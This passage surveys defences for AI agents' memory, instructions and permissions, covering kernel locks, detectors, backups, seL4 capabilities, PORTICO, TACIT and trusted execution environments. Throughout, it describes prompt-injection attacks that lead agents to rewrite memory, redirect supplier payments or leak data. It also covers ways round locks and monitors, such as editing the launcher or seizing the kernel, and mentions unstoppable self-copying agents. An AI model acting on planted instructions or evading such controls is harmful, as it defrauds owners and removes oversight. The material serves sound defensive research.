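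A verified read-only disk lets the kernel detect altered blocks, even if someone edited the disk on another machine. Software computes a short digest of every block on the disk, then digests of those digests, until only one remains. The kernel receives that last digest at start-up, usually with a signature, and uses it to check each block that a program reads. If the block has changed, the read fails.

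Write-once storage accepts new data but doesn't let anyone change or delete what is already there. Recordable optical discs work this way physically. Some cloud storage services do it in software, by blocking attempts to overwrite or delete a file before a set date.

| Lock | Who can undo it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only permission | The file's owner or the superuser | At any time |
| Immutable flag | The superuser, or a process with one specific privilege | At any time |
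| AppArmor profile | An administrator with the superuser's rights | At any time |
| Landlock rules | Nobody, for a running process; whoever controls the launcher, for the next one | At the next start |
| Verified read-only disk | Whoever can approve a new disk image | Usually at the next restart |
| Write-once storage | Nobody on an optical disc; in the cloud, whoever may delete the file | Once the set date has passed |

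Saltzer and Schroeder's chain of permissions, in which someone also has permission to change the rule about who may change a file, applies to all six. If the office agent can edit the launcher's script, its next session could start without any Landlock rules. A verified disk can preserve the owner's instructions, but that won't help if the agent can edit the setting for where the harness looks for them. Write-once storage has a similar weakness if the harness always loads the latest version, because the agent could add a newer one.

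### Fifty-five attacks on one agent

Chen and colleagues built a lightweight agent modeled on OpenClaw and stored its memory, instructions and configuration in ordinary files. They ran it on Linux as an unprivileged user.

The researchers used 176 normal runs of coding, research, operations and general assistance to teach the detectors to recognize ordinary activity. They measured false alarms on another 60 runs, which came from 20 different tasks repeated three times each.

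For the attacks, they drew up a matrix with 23 cells. Each cell combines a target, a way of changing it and, for edits, one of up to four sizes:

| Target | Edit or replace | Add text | Delete | Make unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 4 sizes | 3 sizes | 1 | 1 |
| Instructions | 4 sizes | 3 sizes | 1 | 1 |
| Configuration | 4 sizes | none | none | 1 |

The largest edits replace the whole file, and the smallest change no more than four bytes, but even a small edit can do a lot of damage. In the office agent's settings, changing one digit would raise the approval limit from $1,000 to $9,000 without changing the file's length. Making a file unreadable doesn't alter its contents, but some harnesses skip files they can't read, so the agent might start its next session without its rules.

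The researchers took 43 specific operations from the matrix to try, such as deleting a particular instruction file. They counted an operation as tested only if it led to a valid attack run, and got 55 such runs. In 35, the agent's model made the harmful change after reading a planted message, file or tool output. In the other 20, the researchers carried out the operation themselves under the agent's principal. Those 20 runs can show whether a defence handles the operation, but not whether an attacker could get an agent to perform it.

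### Three locks that also refused the approved update

To test the locks, the researchers tried six operations on the agent's main memory file, MEMORY.md. Three of these, overwriting, adding to and emptying the file, had the same result under every lock, so they share a column here:

| Lock | Overwrite, add to or empty the file | Restore write permission, then overwrite | Move another file into its place | Delete it |
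|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only, owned by the agent | Blocked | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Read-only, owned by the superuser | Blocked | Blocked | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Immutable flag | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| AppArmor | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Landlock | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The agent could still replace a read-only file entirely, so an owner who tested the protection only by trying to write to the file would wrongly conclude that it worked.

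The immutable flag, AppArmor and Landlock blocked everything in this test. However, Chen and colleagues also had the agent's principal make a direct update that the operator had approved, and all three blocked that too. This follows from the overlap argument, since none of these locks receives information about the approval.

The lock doesn't have to stop everyone else's updates. AppArmor and Landlock restrict the agent's processes, so an update broker that runs outside those restrictions should still be able to write to the file. The immutable flag applies to every program, so the broker would need the privilege to clear it, and the file would be exposed until the broker set it again. The study didn't test a broker.

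It also didn't cover every way around a lock. The six operations involved one file, and the attempt to change its permissions counted as a success only if an overwrite followed. An agent under Landlock that owns its instruction file could therefore probably make it unreadable. Transferring ownership of the file to another principal would prevent this, because only a file's owner or the superuser can change its permissions.

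In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested a much weaker protection on a live OpenClaw agent. They told it to be cautious about changing its memory and identity files, which hold its persona, its rules and its owner's profile, and to wait for the owner's approval. Averaged across four models, the share of malicious changes the agent made fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. But the share of legitimate changes it made also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a larger share of the malicious changes (16.8%) than of the legitimate ones (13.2%).

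A kernel lock would have done better on the first count and only slightly worse on the second, so an owner who is willing to lose nearly all of the agent's updates to a file might as well use one.

### Five true alarms and 530 false ones

If the agent must be able to write to a file, the owner can try to detect harmful changes afterward. Chen and colleagues compared nine detectors, including these six:

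| Detector | What triggers an alarm | Attacks caught | False alarms in normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Any difference between the files before and after | 52 of 55 | 32 of 60 |
| Falco | System calls that match a rule about changing self-state | 43 of 55 | 21 of 60 |
| STIDE | A sequence of six system calls that never occurred in training | 55 of 55 | 58 of 60 |
| UNICORN | An unusual pattern of links between processes and files | 35 of 41 | 35 of 47 |
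| Size and timing, by type of work | A write of unusual size, or at an unusual time | 20 of 23 | 7 of 60 |
| FIGS | A small trained model's score for the same kind of features | 13 of 23 | 3 of 60 |

AIDE raised an alarm in all 32 normal runs that changed self-state and in none of the 28 that didn't, so it detects changes but can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. STIDE detected every attack, but its result is no more useful because it also raised an alarm in 26 of the 28 normal runs that left self-state unchanged.

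The last two detectors are more selective, but they work only on writes with a measurable size. That excludes 32 of the 55 attacks, including the deletions and permission changes. FIGS therefore caught only 13 of the 55, or 24%. UNICORN's totals are lower because the software couldn't process some of the runs.

Harmful runs are probably much rarer in practice than in this experiment, which makes the false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose that five of the office agent's next 1,000 runs are harmful. At AIDE's measured rates, the owner could expect

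5 × 52/55 ≈ 5 true alarms

995 × 32/60 ≈ 530 false alarms

About one alarm in 113 would be real. Among runs picked at random, one in 200 would be harmful, so the alarms aren't much help. Spending five minutes on each alarm would take the owner about 45 hours.

FIGS would produce about 50 false alarms, which the owner could check in roughly four hours. But if the attacks were of the same kinds as in the experiment, it would catch only about one of the five.

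These estimates are rough, since the 60 normal runs came from only 20 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for AIDE's false-alarm rate runs from 33% to 73%, or about 330 to 730 false alarms. AIDE would probably raise far fewer false alarms for a coding agent, since only 15% of the normal coding sessions changed any self-state. All the attacks happened in a single step, so the study didn't test an attacker who spreads a change over many small writes.

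AIDE would be much more useful on files the agent never has a reason to change. If the owner locks the agent's instructions and AIDE still reports a difference, either the owner forgot about an edit or the lock failed.

The operating system's records can also help an owner who already knows that an entry is false find out where it came from. In a comparison of 21 attacks with 21 normal runs of the same tasks, the records identified the changed file and the responsible program every time. In 13 of the attacks, the planted text had arrived in a file, and in 12 of those the records linked reading that file to the harmful write. The same kind of link appeared in all 13 matching normal runs, because an agent also reads a file and then writes to another when it takes notes on a document, so the link alone is not evidence of an attack.

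### Backups and the choice of date

To test recovery, Chen and colleagues backed up the agent's files, made one legitimate change, corrupted the files and restored the backup. Restoring the backup worked after ordinary corruption, wherever the backup was stored. When the attack also tried to destroy the backups, only those under a different principal survived. They then tested protected backups against eight attacks on memory, instructions and configuration. They recovered the files byte for byte in every case, and the restored agent passed a separate check that it worked.

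Each restore also erased the legitimate change made after the backup. The experiment included only one such change, so it doesn't show how much an owner would usually lose. The loss depends on the kind of work, since the agent changed far more in a normal operations session than in a coding session. Multiplying the average per session by the number of sessions since the backup would overstate the loss, because several sessions may change the same file.

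The owner must also decide which backup to restore, a choice the experiment took as given. Suppose a false account number for Harlow enters the office agent's memory on March 3, and the firm discovers it on March 24. The March 23 backup contains the false number, while the March 2 backup predates it but lacks three weeks of notes, including one that Harlow now requires a purchase number on every payment. If the owner doesn't know when the false entry arrived, they might have to search the backups one by one.

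The owner could instead delete only the bad line from the current file. That works unless the agent has used the line in other notes, in which case the owner would need a system like MemTX to withdraw those notes too.

Write-once storage suits backups because a hijacked agent couldn't delete them even if it gained superuser rights. Later backups might contain corrupted files, but the old versions would remain.

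### What an owner can freeze

The owner can freeze anything that the agent doesn't need to change in its normal work. For the office agent, this includes the list of what it may access, the approval limit, the payment tool's daily caps, the broker's rules, the detector and backup settings, the launcher, and the harness's code. If the agent doesn't retrain itself, the owner can also freeze its weights, although Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

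Installed tools need a lock too. In Wang and colleagues' tests, skills with hidden harmful scripts caused damage in 77% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, because the agents mostly ran the scripts without reading them. Tools that the agent writes itself can go through the update broker.

Configuration may need to be split into files the agent can edit and files it can't. Locking the whole configuration would have blocked some of the experiment's operations tasks, which included changes to the agent's own settings. An agent that schedules its own jobs has to be able to edit its schedule, so the schedule and the $1,000 approval limit should be in separate files. *Sandlock* can tighten its rules partway through a run, so an agent could write the settings that only have to change once during set-up, then lose access to them before it opened its first email.

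Freezing working memory would stop the agent from learning between sessions. Linux also has an append-only flag, which would preserve the agent's old notes, but it wouldn't block the false account number because that is an addition.

*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides an OpenClaw agent's memory into a policy zone that the agent can't change, a trusted zone, and a low-trust zone for claims from outside. The parts of the agent that plan and act read only the policy and trusted zones. A separate gatekeeper moves a claim from the low-trust zone to the trusted one only if the claim is consistent with the existing contents of those zones.

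The attacks planted plausible advice, such as a rule to copy an extra recipient on certain emails, and then gave the agent an ordinary task in a new session. Of 480 attacks, 372 succeeded without a defence and 6 succeeded with ZoneClaw, and the agent still completed its task in 458 of the 480 trials with ZoneClaw. The gatekeeper matters as much as the frozen policy here, because most of what the agent learns has to pass through it. ZoneClaw enforces its zones by controlling what each part of the agent reads and which tools it can use, rather than through the kernel. The results therefore don't show that it would stop an agent that found another way to write to the files.

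Freezing a written rule doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In a preliminary test, Ma and colleagues gave an agent a habit of adding a short risk review to its documents by planting it in the agent's memory. The agent added the review in 14 of 30 tasks. When they also put a policy against unrequested additions in its memory, it still added the review in 4 of 30. Locking that policy would have kept it intact without changing the result. The owner gets a stronger guarantee by freezing a setting that ordinary software enforces. If the payment tool reads the $1,000 limit from a locked file, it will refuse an unapproved payment of $1,500 even if the agent's notes contain a standing approval.

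## Capabilities tested on agents under attack

A payment tool that reads its limit from a locked file protects the firm only if the agent can't reach the bank some other way. On a capability system, the agent can't do so unless someone gives it access. Alhindi ran teams of AI agents on seL4, a capability system, and measured how many attacks this restriction stopped. Permissions in Alhindi's setup never change after start-up, so it can't support an agent that builds new tools. Two other projects have tested permissions that change while the agent works, and a compiler that checks each program an agent writes.

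### An accounts office in separate compartments

Alhindi's main example is also a firm that pays invoices, but five agents share the work. The email agent reads suppliers' messages, and the invoice agent checks each invoice against the firm's records. The approval agent approves payments and the payment agent makes them. A coordinator deals with the user and maintains the bank's list of payees.

Each agent and each tool runs in its own compartment, which starts with no access to any other. A short policy file lists the tools each agent may call and the agents it may hand work to. Software turns this file into a fixed set of capabilities, which the system creates at startup.

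The bank tool has four functions, each with its own capability. The approval agent can call the function that approves a payment, and the payment agent can call the one that makes it, so neither can complete a payment alone. With every call, the kernel also gives the tool a number that identifies the caller. The caller can't change this number, so a hijacked email agent can't pose as the approval agent.

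### From 48% to 7%

Alhindi measured the effect with AgentDojo's banking and workplace-chat tasks, which include 249 cases with a planted instruction and 37 tasks without one. An agent using GPT-4o mini ran each of them three times in each set-up. The agent had capabilities for every function in one set-up, and only for the functions that the user's task needed in the other. The model received descriptions of every function in both, so only the capabilities differed.

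| | Every function | Only the task's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 358 of 747 (48%) | 52 of 747 (7%) |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks completed with no attack | 68% | 58% |

Moving the agent to seL4 made little difference by itself, since 52% of attacks succeeded on the ordinary version of AgentDojo. When the model was attacked under the narrower permissions, it attempted 2,095 calls to functions it had no capability for, and the kernel blocked them all.

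The kernel caused only part of the drop. Of the 358 attacks that succeeded with every function available, it stopped 233 by refusing a function the attack needed. Another 90 failed without such a refusal, for example because the model didn't follow the planted instruction that time. The remaining 35 succeeded again, and 17 attacks that had failed before now succeeded.

A second test removed this luck by giving the attacker full control of the agent. A script took the model's place and made every call that the attacker's goal required. It succeeded in 248 of 249 cases when every function was available. The kernel stopped 181 of those 248 attacks (73%) when the script was limited to the task's functions.

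That figure depends on what AgentDojo's attackers want, not on how easily a model is fooled. In the banking tasks, the kernel stopped 97 attacks, and Garby and colleagues found that the same number needed a step outside the user's task. An attacker who knew which functions a task used could choose a goal that needed only those functions, and the kernel would not stop the attack.

Every attack that succeeded with the narrower permissions used only functions the task needed. About half of the successful attacks that worked by fooling the model used the function for sending money. The user's task needed that function to pay a bill, and the attack made the agent pay the wrong person. Checks on a call's arguments, such as CaMeL's, could stop some of these attacks.

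Leaks have the same problem. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that if a monitor checks neither the content nor the quantity of what an agent sends, it cannot prevent a leak to a permitted destination that outsiders can observe. For instance, if the office agent is allowed to email Harlow, a capability check alone won't stop it from emailing Harlow the payroll.

Completed tasks fell from 68% to 58%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). But with only 37 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real loss of that size. Some tasks failed because the model tried to call a function the task didn't need and the kernel refused the call.

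### Permissions taken from the answer key

Alhindi took each task's permissions from AgentDojo's reference solution, which lists the calls that complete the task. An owner who sets permissions before knowing the task would probably grant more, and Alhindi acknowledges that more attacks could then succeed.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) points out that an agent's needs can change as new subgoals appear. A fixed set of permissions wide enough for every task will often be too wide for the current one. Models can also make mistakes when asked to choose the permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites an evaluation in which coding agents frequently left out permissions they needed and included others they didn't.

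*AGENTCAP* (2026) instead issues capabilities for each request while the agent runs. In one demonstration, it issued only the four capabilities, out of eight, that the task required, and it blocked no legitimate actions. It reduced successful attacks in every test on AgentDojo and a similar benchmark, and to zero in both tests with GPT-5.4.

The 48% and 7% also depend on the model tested, which limits their use to an owner today. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack with no defence in place, so a current model would probably start from a much lower rate. The test with the script is more useful here because it used no model.

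The prototype also falls outside the configurations that seL4's proofs cover. Its agents reach their model through a program on the host machine. That program handles every conversation and must be trustworthy too.

### Five agents that each follow the rule

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of thumb for limiting the damage from prompt injection. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

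- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An email assistant with all three properties could read a hostile message, collect private emails and send them to the attacker. Its developer could remove one, for example by letting it write only to trusted recipients. If a task requires all three, Meta says the agent needs supervision, either by a person or through another reliable check.

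The rule doesn't cover a model that misbehaves without an attacker's influence, and Meta lists agents' own mistakes among the risks the rule doesn't address. The rule allows an agent that never reads untrusted text to have both of the other properties, and such an agent can still do harm.

Alhindi applied the rule to the accounts office, first to each agent alone and then to the team. All five agents pass alone:

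| Agent | Reads outside text directly | Has private data | What it can change | How a supplier's text could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Yes | No | Nothing | From the inbox |
| Invoice | No | Yes | The ledger | From the email agent |
| Coordinator | No | Yes | The ledger, the payee list, whether an agent runs | From the invoice agent |
| Approval | No | Yes | The ledger, approvals | In the invoice agent's ledger notes |
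| Payment | No | Yes | The ledger, payments | In the invoice agent's ledger notes |

The whole-team check follows text from one agent to the next. It draws an arrow from agent x to agent y if x can hand text to y, or if x can write to a tool that y reads. Let R(U) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach along these arrows, and R(P) the set that private data can reach. Let C be the set of agents that can change or send something. The team breaks the rule if some agent belongs to all three sets:

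R(U) ∩ R(P) ∩ C ≠ ∅

Every agent except the email agent does, so four of the five fail as members of the team.

The check takes its arrows from the specification that the kernel enforces, so agents can't pass text by any other route except covert channels. An owner can run the check before the agents start. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) also analyses permissions at the design stage, to find out how several agents' permissions might combine in a company.

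The categories are coarse, however. The invoice agent fails the check even though it can only change a ledger, and only by adding entries. The check shows where an attack could spread, but someone still has to work out how much harm it could do there.

A single agent with a memory file can break the rule, because Meta applies the rule to one session at a time and the file carries text between sessions. The ledger in Alhindi's check similarly carries text between agents.

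### A planted note and a parser

Alhindi then tested whether text would travel along these routes. The test email came from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the supplier's mailbox. The email contained a genuine invoice, details of a new bank account, and a request for any AI assistant to update the supplier's record before approving the invoice. The inbox also held two legitimate invoices, and the user asked the coordinator to process all the invoices.

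The note reached the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs. In seven of those, the coordinator changed the supplier's account, and in one it also replaced the accounts of the other two suppliers. The attacker received no money during the test because the approvals had used the old account details, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

Alhindi repaired the team by replacing the email agent with a parser, a small program with no model in it. The parser passed on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In 40 more runs, no part of the note reached any agent and no account changed. Forty runs alone couldn't rule out an occasional failure, but the parser also left the note no way to reach the agents.

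This repair works because the team needs only a few fixed fields. The firm would have to process a supplier's real change of bank by hand, because the parser drops that information too. The agents also couldn't learn from an email that Harlow now wants a purchase number on every payment. If a team needs the full text, Alhindi suggests denying the exposed agents either private data or the ability to act, or removing the links that pass them the text.

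### What a fixed team leaves untested

None of Alhindi's agents could install a tool, start a helper or gain a permission after start-up, which is the most important limit on applying the results to an agent that changes itself.

The test with the script covers part of that case. The attacker could run any code inside the agent's compartment, including code the agent might have written for itself, and gained no new capabilities by doing so. But the experiment didn't test a new tool that needs its own permissions, or a new link between two agents. Someone has to decide whether to allow those, and the whole-team check would then have to run again.

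*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system designed for agents that evolve. The system checks each operation at the moment it is attempted, and allows it only if the agent's settings, identity, current capabilities and any limit on the task all permit it. It separately checks whether the information may flow to its destination. These checks would therefore apply to a new tool whenever it acted, and would not depend on an analysis made before the tool existed.

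### Permissions that end with the subtask

Coding agents often need a file for only one step, yet many have access to it for the whole task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a reference monitor that withdraws such permissions when the step ends.

In one example, an agent adds a timeout setting to a file named api.py and must then make a matching change in serialization.py. A contract written in advance gives the agent access to the first file, lets it request access to the second, and forbids access to a nearby file of packaging notes.

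1. The agent requests access to the second file. PORTICO checks the request against the contract and issues a handle, a reference that works only for that file, for the approved uses and during that step.
2. The agent reads and edits the file through the handle.
3. PORTICO cancels the handle once the tests pass.
4. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

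The agent can't keep a permission by claiming that it hasn't finished. PORTICO accepts only trusted signals, such as a person's decision or the result of a test that PORTICO itself started.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. The agent completed the task in all ten runs with both systems. After the task, the comparison system let the agent reread the file every time, and PORTICO never did. In six further cases, a model received a planted instruction to reuse an old permission to write a file, alter version-control data or contact a server. The comparison system allowed all six actions, and PORTICO allowed none.

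These results follow almost directly from the two designs. They confirm that PORTICO withdraws permissions correctly, but they don't measure how often a working agent would misuse an old permission.

Agents completed fewer tasks with PORTICO. On one set of coding tasks, agents using it completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for agents that had a fixed list of permissions. Agents that had only their initial permissions and couldn't request more completed 21%. In a supplementary test on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 cases with PORTICO and all 42 with the system that never withdrew permissions. Some of the contracts had closed a permission too early, with no trusted way to reopen it.

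PORTICO also can't remove information the model has already read. If the office agent had access to the payroll for ten minutes and read it, the salaries would remain in its context after the access ended, and it could copy them into its notes if it was allowed to write there.

The contract has to list in advance every permission the agent might request. PORTICO also has to classify each command by what it does, and it refuses commands it can't classify unless someone explicitly approves them. A tool the agent had just written would probably need that approval or a new entry in PORTICO's catalogue.

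### A compiler that checks each new program

Another option is to analyse the new tool itself. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system in which an agent acts by writing short programs in Scala. A compiler checks each program before it runs.

Compilers commonly give every value a type, such as "number" or "text", and reject programs that misuse it. TACIT's compiler also includes in the type any capabilities that the value can use. A function that turns text into a number without using any capability has the type

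String -> Int

If the function can also use a capability named email, its type becomes

String ->{email} Int

This helps against the tool that sends the payroll to an outsider every night. The office agent may read the payroll and may send email, so seL4's theorem does not rule out emailing the payroll. In TACIT, the owner could put the payroll in a folder marked as classified. A program that opened it would receive a sealed value and could process the contents only with functions of the first kind, so the compiler would reject a function that emailed them.

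The agent could still calculate the average salary, but the result would be sealed too. The owner could read it on a separate display, while the model would receive only a row of asterisks.

Odersky and colleagues tested capabilities on a software project with a folder of secrets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5 each faced 120 trials with planted instructions and 11 in which the user tried to extract the secrets. Neither model revealed any secrets when the folder was sealed. Without the seal, Sonnet leaked secrets in two trials and MiniMax in 11, mostly at the user's request.

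Odersky and colleagues also ran two other models on all four groups of AgentDojo tasks. One of 1,926 attacks counted as a success, and in that case the agent had only quoted a hotel review that mentioned the attacker's hotel. They consider TACIT's task completion rate comparable to CaMeL's, but the results vary widely. With o4-mini, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks and CaMeL 81%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64% of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1%.

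Writing Scala didn't seem to make the agents much less capable. On customer-service tasks, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On a bug-fixing test, one model's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7%.

TACIT requires trust in much more code than seL4 does, including the Scala compiler and the software that runs the programs. Machine-checked proofs cover the core of the type system, but not yet the restricted version of Scala that the agents use. A program can also leak a secret through how long it takes to run, or start an outside program that the compiler hasn't checked. Odersky and colleagues therefore recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical.

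The types track which capabilities a program can use, not whether it uses them well. If the office agent wrote a new tool with permission to make payments, the compiler would accept the tool whether it paid Harlow or the thief.

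## Trusted execution environments and the attacks on them

File permissions, Landlock's rules and the sandbox around a new script all depend on the operating system's kernel. An agent that used a bug to take control of the kernel could remove them all. Hardware makers designed trusted execution environments to protect a program even from an attacker who controls the kernel or owns the machine. Their usefulness to the owner of an AI agent depends on which program runs inside them.

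### How a processor shuts out the machine's owner

Cloud companies often run many customers' programs on one physical computer. Each customer gets a virtual machine, a software imitation of a whole computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor manages the virtual machines and can normally read and change everything in them.

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) removes that access. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains that a protected virtual machine's data is readable only inside the processor. The processor encrypts the data with a key unique to that virtual machine before sending it to main memory, and checks it for tampering when it returns. When the processor switches to other work, it clears or isolates whatever the virtual machine left in the processor's internal storage.

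AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, also gives each virtual machine its own encryption key. Encryption alone wouldn't stop a hypervisor from replacing a page of memory with an older encrypted copy. AMD (2020) therefore added a table that records the owner of every page, and the processor blocks anyone else from writing to it. A virtual machine that reads a private page should get either the value it last wrote or an error. If a payment program had lowered its limit from $5,000 to $1,000, the hypervisor couldn't restore the old limit in memory.

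AI models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are outside both boundaries. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines NVIDIA's extension for its H100 GPU, which works only alongside a protected virtual machine on the main processor. The GPU and its driver agree on a secret at start-up and derive keys from it. They then exchange encrypted data through memory that the host (the physical machine and its system software) can read. A firewall also blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers.

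The researchers found that the GPU encrypted the contents of commands but not all the information about them, so a hostile host could track the commands and perhaps reorder, repeat or drop some. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 also leaves its own memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted, and that NVIDIA's next generation encrypts both.

### A signed statement of what started

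Attestation lets someone check a protected virtual machine from a distance. With TDX, it works like this:

1. The verifier sends a nonce, a number it has never used before.
2. Software in the virtual machine requests a report containing the nonce and the machine's measurements, which are digests of the software it has loaded.
3. An Intel program on the same computer confirms that the report came from that computer's processor, and signs it.
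4. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to Intel, that the keys are still valid and that the firmware is up to date. It also checks the nonce, which would be wrong in an old report.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with the values it expects. If they match, it can send the virtual machine a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk.

On AMD's chips, a separate security processor measures the virtual machine's initial contents and signs the reports, which the virtual machine can request at any time. NVIDIA's GPUs sign a report with digests of their firmware and settings, which the verifier compares with reference values from NVIDIA. This report doesn't cover the model's weights, so software in the virtual machine has to measure them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer Blackwell systems in which the GPU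 releases its session keys only after the reports from both the CPU and the GPU pass verification.

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) notes that Intel provides the means to confirm that an attestation report is genuine, but customers must judge its contents against their own policy to decide whether to trust the environment.

### What one changed weight does to the measurement

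A measurement is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any amount of data into a short digest. The chain starts from a fixed value and adds each item in turn:

new = H(old, item)

TDX uses the SHA-384 hash function, which produces 48-byte digests. Software can add to TDX's runtime registers but can't remove or change earlier entries, according to *Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026).

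In a toy version, H(old, item) is the remainder when 10 × old + item is divided by 97, and the starting value is 0. Suppose 12 represents the office agent's harness, 45 its weights and 30 its payment tool.

| Version | After the harness | After the weights | After the payment tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12 | 68 | 31 |
| One weight changed, so 45 becomes 46 | 12 | 69 | 41 |
| Payment tool changed, so 30 becomes 31 | 12 | 68 | 32 |

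A verifier that checks for 31 would reject both altered versions. Loading the same items in a different order also changes the result. The toy function has only 97 possible values, so an attacker could easily find a harmful tool that also gives 31. SHA-384 has 2<sup>384</sup> possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a match.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a chain of this kind for a model that helps assess grant applications. It would cover the program that runs the model, the weights, the scoring rubric and the prompt template. The funding agency would publish a signed list of approved digests in advance, so a substituted model or rubric would fail the check. But if the approved rubric were unfair, attestation would show only that the agency had applied it consistently.

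In TDX, software inside the virtual machine also does some of the measuring. The initial firmware's measurement has its own register, which is finalized before the machine starts. After that, each piece of software has to measure the next one before running it. An agent that took over the measuring software couldn't erase earlier measurements, but it could run a new tool without recording it.

### Why a suspect agent is the wrong program to put inside

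These designs protect a workload from the machine's owner. AMD's threat model treats the virtual machine as "fully trusted" and the hypervisor, device drivers and other virtual machines as possible attackers. Cheng and colleagues count all the software inside a TDX virtual machine as part of the trusted computing base. An owner who suspects the agent needs to protect the machine from the workload instead.

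Suppose the firm rents a protected virtual machine and runs the office agent in it. The cloud company can no longer read the firm's invoices, but a monitoring tool on the host can't examine the agent's memory either. The firm can install monitoring inside the virtual machine, but an agent that gained control of the operating system there could disable it. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, compare the environment to a "black box" that can conceal the program, its input and its output.

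The environment also doesn't limit what the agent sends out. Network traffic has to pass through memory that the host can read, so AMD recommends encrypting it with a protocol such as HTTPS. A firewall on the host could then detect where the agent was sending data and how much, but not read the data. The agent could still leak the payroll to anyone it is allowed to email, and a forged invoice could mislead it as easily as before.

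The machine's operator can still turn the agent off, because AMD's design guarantees that the hypervisor can end a virtual machine at any time. An agent that could pay for copies of itself on many operators' machines would be harder to stop. Allen and colleagues list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI agents with decentralised networks and cryptocurrency.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) surveys the use of trusted execution environments for agents, mainly as a defence against a malicious or compromised infrastructure operator. It points out that protecting the model doesn't automatically protect the agent's memory service, its tools or its messages to other agents. Several hardware components seem mature enough for limited uses, but the survey found no established framework that combines them to protect a whole agent.

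### The guard inside, the agent outside

Trusted execution environments are better used to protect the software that restrains the agent. An update broker normally relies on the kernel to keep the agent out, so if the office agent gained control of the kernel, it could rewrite the broker's rules or copy its keys. Running the broker in its own protected virtual machine would prevent this.

However, protecting the broker's approvals isn't enough if the agent controls the host, because it could change the harness that checks them and run unapproved scripts. The firm therefore needs to protect something that an outside party will insist on, such as the key that the bank requires for every payment. It could put that key in the protected virtual machine, along with the payment tool and the register of supplier accounts. The agent could then run any script on the host, but the bank would refuse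 a payment that wasn't signed with that key.

An agent that controlled the host could still stop the payment tool from running, delay its messages or send it forged invoices. It might also change the tool's clock, which Cheng and colleagues list among the inputs a hostile host can alter. If the tool allows $5,000 a day, moving the clock forward a day could release another $5,000. The tool should therefore get the date from a source the agent can't alter, such as a signed message from the bank.

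The broker can sign each log entry and link the entries in a hash chain, which would reveal a change in the middle. But an agent that controlled the disk could delete the last ten entries and leave a shorter chain that still looked valid. To detect this, the firm would need to store the latest digest somewhere else. Bicakci recommends an append-only log with built-in consistency proofs, so that anyone can detect a deleted or altered entry.

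AMD's chips also let a guard share a virtual machine with the software it restrains. SEV-SNP can divide the machine's memory among four privilege levels. A guard at the highest level can make pages read-only for the levels below, and no level can grant permissions it lacks. The guard could therefore keep the harness's code unchanged even if the agent took over the operating system at the lowest level. Like ordinary memory protection, this wouldn't protect notes that the agent must be able to write.

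If the firm has a second computer that the agent can't access, an ordinary broker running on it may be enough. A trusted execution environment adds the most when the guard has to share a machine with the agent or run on someone else's.

### Proof that a guardrail ran

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system for people who use an agent that someone else runs. The agent's developer may promise that a guardrail, a program that checks requests and responses, screens everything the agent does. Users normally can't verify this, and the developer may not want to show them the agent's private instructions.

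The system puts the guardrail in a trusted execution environment, inside a wrapper program whose code is public. The hardware measures the wrapper as it loads, and the developer's private agent loads afterward. The wrapper handles all the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls. For a request x and a response r, it obtains a signed statement containing the wrapper's measurement and a digest of the two:

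d = Hash(x, r)

The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with that of the public code and recomputes d. If all three checks pass, the response came through that version of the guardrail and has not been altered since.

Jin and colleagues tested the system with an OpenClaw agent on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The checks detected all 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code, all 100 attempts to alter the signed statement, and all 100 attempts to alter the response. Running in the protected environment made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. Producing each signed statement took about another tenth of a second. The protected server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary server that could run the agent, mainly because the enclave needs enough memory for the whole guardrail program and its operating system.

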